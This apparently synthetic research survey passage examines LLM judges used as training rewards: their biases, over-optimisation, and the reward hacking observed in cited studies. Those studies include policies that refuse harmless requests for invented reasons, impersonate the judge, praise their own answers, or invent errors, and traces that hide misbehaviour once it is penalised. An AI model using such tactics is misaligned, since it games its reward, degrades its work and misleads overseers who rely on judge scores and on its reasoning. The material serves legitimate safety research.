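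Training can teach a judge when to use a tool. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to write Python code, run it and read the result before giving a verdict. During training, the judge earned 1 for a right verdict if it also followed the required format and used its tools properly, 0.1 for any other right verdict, and 0 for a wrong one. Across seven benchmarks, its largest gains over judges that reason only in text were 6.4% when scoring outputs separately and 7.7% when comparing two.

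### Length, style and related models

The long, faulty proofs in FormalRewardBench raise concerns about length bias but don't isolate the effect of length, because they contain different mistakes from the shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did better on the long proofs than on proofs with one small change. But CompassJudger's 2% score suggests that impressive-looking length can badly mislead weaker judges.

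*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* measures the effect of style more directly, using critiques, which are close to what a checking policy writes. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B to rate critiques of philosophical and strategic arguments. Among critiques that an expert considered almost worthless, the model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of those written by language models but only 10% of those written by people. Selection may explain part of this gap, because other judge models had already filtered the model-written critiques and may have kept those that judges tend to overrate.

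Within a group of traces, a judge's general preference for model-written text mostly cancels out because the same policy wrote every trace. The preference still raises the scores of the traces that sound most fluent or confident. Rewriting the critiques barely changed the ratings, so the ratings didn't depend on particular words.

After fine-tuning on expert ratings, the model gave none of the worthless critiques 0.9 or more, and its ranking errors fell about halfway to the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. To get a score, a program reads the probability the judge assigns to each digit from 0 to 9 as its next word and averages the digits, weighted by those probabilities. If the judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the score is 7.4. Because no rating is sampled, the score is the same every time, and there are fewer ties than with whole numbers. Nobody has yet trained a policy on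 this judge's scores, and its developers expect reward hacking to be a major problem when someone does.

A judge may also be too lenient towards models that make the same mistakes as it does. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, measured how often 18 models from six families failed the same questions. If two models each independently fail 10% of a set of equally easy questions, they should fail together on about 1% of them. If they fail together on 6%, the extra 5 points suggest a shared weakness. The more two models' failures overlapped beyond chance, the more one tended to accept the other's wrong answers (a correlation of 0.51). On a separate set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.44.

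A judge that approves exactly the mistakes the policy is likely to make is a worse problem than one that prefers familiar writing. A panel of judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges whose failures overlapped with those of the other judges or the model being assessed, which improved accuracy by 3.5 points over a simple majority vote.

### Whether several criteria give several signals

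Asking a judge for several scores may give little more information than asking for one. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate reasoning traces from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness, clarity and how well the reasoning justified the answer. Every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.9, so they used only the overall score.

If k scores all have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them reduces random variation about as much as averaging

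k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent scores. For four scores with a correlation of 0.9, this is 4 / 3.7, or 1.08. The three extra scores add almost nothing.

Some of the correlation may be real, because clear reasoning is often also complete. The judge also saw the right answer, which could have influenced all four scores even though the prompt told it to ignore whether the model had reached that answer. A third possible cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every individual score. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls by default for this reason. The drawback is that four criteria then require four calls.

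*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) had GPT-4o mini rate traces on faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factuality. Scores on the first three had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Factuality, which covers whether a trace sticks to the problem without hallucinating, had correlations of only 0.35 to 0.61 with the others. A separate score for hallucinated errors could therefore give the policy information that a general quality score doesn't, whereas separate scores for clarity and coherence probably wouldn't.

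## What happens when a model is trained hard against the judge?

A judge that scores fixed outputs accurately can still fail as a reward. Training makes high-scoring traces more common, including any that the judge scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a judge scores almost every trace correctly but gives a ten to one kind of worthless trace, which the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. A test on 1,000 traces has only about a 10% chance of including one. If training doubles the share of these traces every 50 steps, they make up 1% of all traces after about 330 steps and more than half after 620. By then the judge is wrong most of the time, even though its weights and prompt haven't changed.

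Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, called over-optimisation, on trained reward models in 2023. As training went on, the score used as the reward kept rising, while a more reliable score rose and then fell.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, a stand-in for the truth, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to match its 0-to-9 scores for answers to everyday user requests. Some of these small judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before giving a score, and others gave a score immediately. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 requests kept out of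 training.

Most policies trained by a judge that didn't reason eventually got a perfect 9 from that judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent the fall. Penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the original model didn't prevent it either, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request.

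| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect) | Gold judge's scores for the policies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge's | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge's | 89.3 | High |

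Training against the judge with the best agreement on a fixed test produced policies that badly hacked the reward, while training against the judge with the worst agreement produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on that test would have learned almost nothing about how training would go.

But the high scores in the last two rows are also a bad sign. They rose slowly until between 700 and 1,000 training steps, then jumped. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same adversarial strategy in all of them. The policy refused harmless requests for invented reasons, added text that interfered with the grading, and praised its own response. The grading prompt already contained rules against such tricks. Even after the researchers rewrote it several times to target this strategy,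 the gold judge still gave the strategy high scores.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, this policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, which placed it above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It won only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a policy trained with a judge that compares outputs in pairs won 86% on those. The two policies based on Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce an exploit this general.

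The paper concludes that reasoning judges are more effective, which is true if the aim is to get high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Judges trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning probably also picked up its blind spots, which would explain the results in the table. A policy that learned to fool one of these judges would then fool the gold judge too, while exploits learned against other judges would not carry over.

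Reasoning by the judge seems to slow hacking. Judges that learned to write about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse hacking than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results. In these experiments, running a reasoning judge took as many computers as training the policy.

### Whether the judge or the gap matters more

Reward hacking may depend on how much more capable the policy is than its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as getting worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Alternatively, the judge's own quality may matter most, whatever policy it scores.

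In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems against various judges in 12 pairings. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference. It was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no".

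The next table shows six of the pairings, all with the smaller policy. The second column gives the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. A wrong answer counts as accepted if it scores above the threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge | Right answer scored above wrong one | Wrong answers accepted, before training → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
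|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 83% | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 76% | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |

None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy by more than four points on average. When Wang replaced the judge with the true answers, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have failed to improve for other reasons. The judge presumably caused the collapse to 2%, because training with the true answers produced no similar drop.

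These policies wrote fluent, confident solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic error, and used no elaborate tricks. In one case, every step was right except the last addition. Training had led the policies to produce the kinds of wrong solution that the judge tends to miss.

The accuracy of the sampled solutions rose early in training in 11 of the 12 pairings, so this could easily have looked like progress. In the four pairings that Wang checked, the policy was mostly giving its most common answer more often, and the accuracy of that answer had barely changed.

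One comparison clearly contradicts the gap explanation. The 3B judge has 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, and the 7B judge has 4.9 times as many as the larger one. If the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. But it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. Better judges also ended up less fooled (a correlation of −0.69 with the measure in the second column).

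Still, 12 pairings are too few to rule out the gap, and none tested a policy much stronger than its judge. A judge's size is also a poor guide. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters came to accept 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected.

A fixed test was somewhat informative here but useless in the work by Liu and colleagues, which may be because the judges were so different. The judges in this experiment varied a lot in quality and had no special training, while those in Liu and colleagues' work had all learned to agree with the same gold judge and scored within four points of each other. A fixed test can probably eliminate bad judges but can't rank the good ones.

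### What the score leaves out

Training on a judge can also make a model worse at some tasks even when the model hasn't learned to fool the judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes an experimental model for English and Indian languages, trained on a judge's comparisons of open-ended answers. The model gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge. But its scores fell by 24 to 38 points on tasks where the right response is a short phrase copied from a passage. It usually still found the phrase but put it in a sentence, a habit from conversation that was wrong for these tasks. The share of its translations into English that were in English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and it often just copied the source text.

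The judge never saw the model's private reasoning, so the length of that reasoning drifted. To control it, Raj and colleagues gave a bonus to the shortest reasoning in each group. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved. Rewarding a target length instead shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered performance on AIME problems by more than 25 points. They finally penalised only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

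A designer who wants a checking policy to report fewer errors could run into the same problem. A bonus for the shortest list of errors would reward an empty list. Penalizing only lists longer than some generous limit would avoid this.

Raj and colleagues also tried to restrain the judge by having a program check the answers to 30% of the prompts. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all 16 of its attempts will get the same mark with probability

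p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶,

which is 44% if p is 0.95. The system discards such groups, and it lost 35% to 49% of the program-checked ones this way. It discarded none of the judged groups, because the judge had to rank every pair it compared. The intended 70:30 mixture became roughly 80:20, and they stopped the run after 30 steps. A developer who adds reliable checks to a judge's scores should therefore measure how much of the training signal comes from each.

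Limiting the judge's replies to 4,096 tokens lowered its score on a test of judges from 88.3 to 83.7, because some replies ended before they reached a verdict.

Raj and colleagues reversed most of the damage to the policy by training it to match the word probabilities of its version from before training against the judge. This recovered 81% of the losses and kept most of the gains, but it lowered scores by 2.6 points on a test of following instructions and by 4.8 points on simple maths in Indian languages.

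### Why false acceptances do more harm

A judge can accept a bad trace or reject a good one. Within a single GRPO group, both mistakes affect training equally strongly, because a lone high score and a lone low score get equal and opposite advantages.

When the judge accepts a bad trace, training makes that kind of trace more common, so the judge repeats the mistake more often. Wrongly rejecting a good trace makes that kind rarer, so the mistake comes up less often, and the policy can usually find another kind of good trace that the judge accepts. For example, one model switched to Chinese when its checker rejected English.

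The experiments cited in the survey by Yang and colleagues fit this argument. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that training can tolerate some noise in the reward, but false acceptances generally do more damage than false rejections. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, while false acceptances that the policy could exploit made learning stall or collapse.

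*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly argues that rewarding a bad answer teaches flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. That understates the harm of false rejections under GRPO, which makes a rejected trace less probable. If a judge rejects every form of some good behaviour, the policy can't find an accepted form and will lose that behaviour.

### Which exploits the penalty closes

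When a policy checks existing work, a false acceptance means that the judge accepts an invented error, and a false rejection means that it rejects a real one. The earlier calculation, which assumed a judge that is always right, showed that when all the material is faulty, reporting an error is worthwhile under the pens rubric if the error has more than a 0.44 probability of being real. With a fallible judge, the threshold applies instead to b, the probability that the judge accepts the report, and whether the error is real matters only insofar as it affects b.

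The penalty therefore discourages invented errors that the judge can easily check, such as a claim that 170 − 20 is not 150. It does not discourage invented errors that the judge accepts half the time, and it also discourages reports of real errors that are too subtle for the judge to confirm. Over many training steps, the policy can shift from false claims that the judge easily rejects to ones that it often accepts.

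Including error-free solutions discourages the policy from inventing errors. If half the solutions are error-free and the policy can't tell which, reporting nothing scores 6.5 on average and a report that the judge believes scores 9, so inventing an error raises the expected score only if the judge believes it more than 72% of the time. A reference also helps, since it lowers b for invented errors and raises it for real ones.

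Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions. They rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution, with no penalty for hallucinated errors. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped and to quibble about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic turned to invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the question, which easily swayed the judge. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but this made no difference to what it eventually learned. Instructing the policy to be honest therefore does not replace a reward that depends on honesty.

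A penalty for hallucinated errors would have reduced some of these behaviours but not others.

| Behaviour | Effect of the penalty | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every possible suspicion | Discourages it, if the judge checks each claim | A reference |
| Inventing errors that are easy to check | Discourages it | Clean material |
| Inventing errors that the judge cannot check | Little effect | A demonstration that a program can run |
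| Making true but trivial complaints | No effect | A minimum level of seriousness |
| Writing text aimed at the judge | No effect | Removing such text before judging |
| Criticising vaguely | Encourages it | Requiring a location, a reason and a consequence |
| Reporting nothing | Encourages it | A lower score for missed errors |

Vague criticism is the least studied of these. A remark that the second half of a proof "could be more rigorous" is hard to call false, so the rubric gives no clear reason to score it 0. If the judge gives it a 6 as a partly correct report, such remarks become a safe choice when the policy is uncertain. The simplest remedy is to score a criticism the same as reporting nothing unless it names a particular step and explains what is wrong with it.

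### Adding a critic to help the judge

Kenton and colleagues trained their critic as a way to protect the solver's reward. In their version of debate, the solver writes a solution, the critic argues against it, and a weaker judge with fixed weights reads both. The solver and critic are the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is the smaller Flash Lite. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

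| Reward for the solver | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Holds for many steps |
| Known right answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge and the known answers, but its stability may matter more. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its outputs. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A developer could watch for such a change without knowing the right answers.

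The gains came with several drawbacks. Debate took longer to reach its peak, because only half of each batch trained the solver, and two-player training was stable only at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Debate also needed a limit on the length of critiques, because without one the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of up to 150 words, and they think hacking by the critic is the default outcome unless a designer restricts the players. However, a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

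Other changes didn't help. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and when the solver had to write in numbered steps, its performance peaked lower and then declined rapidly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a critic without training any policy, measuring how accurately a weak judge labelled answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic cut the judge's false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, with false rejections about the same, but made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the work itself from 67%–82% to 16%–31%, and the judge started summarising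 the critic's opinion instead.

Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing. A critic would therefore need little compute, but its benefit may not last during training. In preliminary training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic, perhaps because the solver learned to evade them.

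In the recipe described here, the policy is already a critic, so the natural equivalent is an opponent model that defends the material. It would earn a reward for showing that an error the policy reported doesn't exist. None of these studies tested that design. The results above suggest it would work only if the defender were good at spotting false reports and the judge checked its arguments.

### Second judges, references and early stopping

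A developer can keep one judge out of training and use it only to check the results. This catches exploits specific to the training judge. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled various Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked on the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the larger ones partly worked.

An exploit can also transfer almost completely between judges, like the one that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues cite another experiment in which convincing but wrong answers fooled judges from several model families. They also report that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it. Low scores from a second judge probably mean something is wrong, but high scores are much weaker evidence that nothing is.

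References and program checks are better protection because they don't depend on a model's judgment. Yang and colleagues describe a system called SPELL, in which a checker that learned only from its own majority votes could drift until it labelled every answer correct. Comparing its updates with rule-based results on questions with known answers limited the drift. A judge given a reference is still vulnerable because it also has to read the policy's text, which can misrepresent the reference or influence the verdict.

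Stopping training early helps if the developer knows when to stop, but the judge's scores can't show this because they keep rising after the policy's real performance has peaked. Raj and colleagues deliberately chose a version from step 20 that was not the one the judge scored highest, and it already had the damage described above. The developer needs a fairly large set of examples with trusted labels. On the 200 problems that Wang used, the standard error of an accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of two points could easily go unnoticed. Getting the standard error down to one point at an accuracy of 73% would take about 2,000 problems. For a checking policy, some of these examples must be clean and some faulty, because total accuracy could stay level while the policy misses fewer errors but invents more.

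### Rewarding the reasoning that overseers read

People and monitoring systems can learn what a model is doing and why by reading its reasoning trace, because the trace is partly a record of how the model reached its answer. Rewarding the trace itself also trains the model to write whatever the judge scores highly, which may no longer match how it reached the answer. For example, penalising a model for describing misbehaviour in its reasoning can teach it to omit the description and continue misbehaving.

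Kenton et al. and Raj et al. both hid the policy's private reasoning from the judge, which scored only the visible response. This removes the direct reward for making private reasoning look good, but training can still change that reasoning. The same weights produce both texts, so habits that training encourages in one can spread to the other. A separate reward can also reshape the reasoning, as the length bonus did when it eliminated the reasoning altogether.

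This recipe scores the trace, so a developer should treat traces from a model trained this way as written for the judge. In the image experiments by Jia and colleagues, the judge-scored traces supported their answers more often, which helps readers. But a model can write an argument that supports its answer without having used that argument to find it.

A safer design would let the policy reason in private and score only its short report of each error, with the location and the evidence. The judge could still check every reported error against the material, but it could no longer reward the policy for reasoning well. To keep a more honest record, the designer would give up part of the reason for using a judge.
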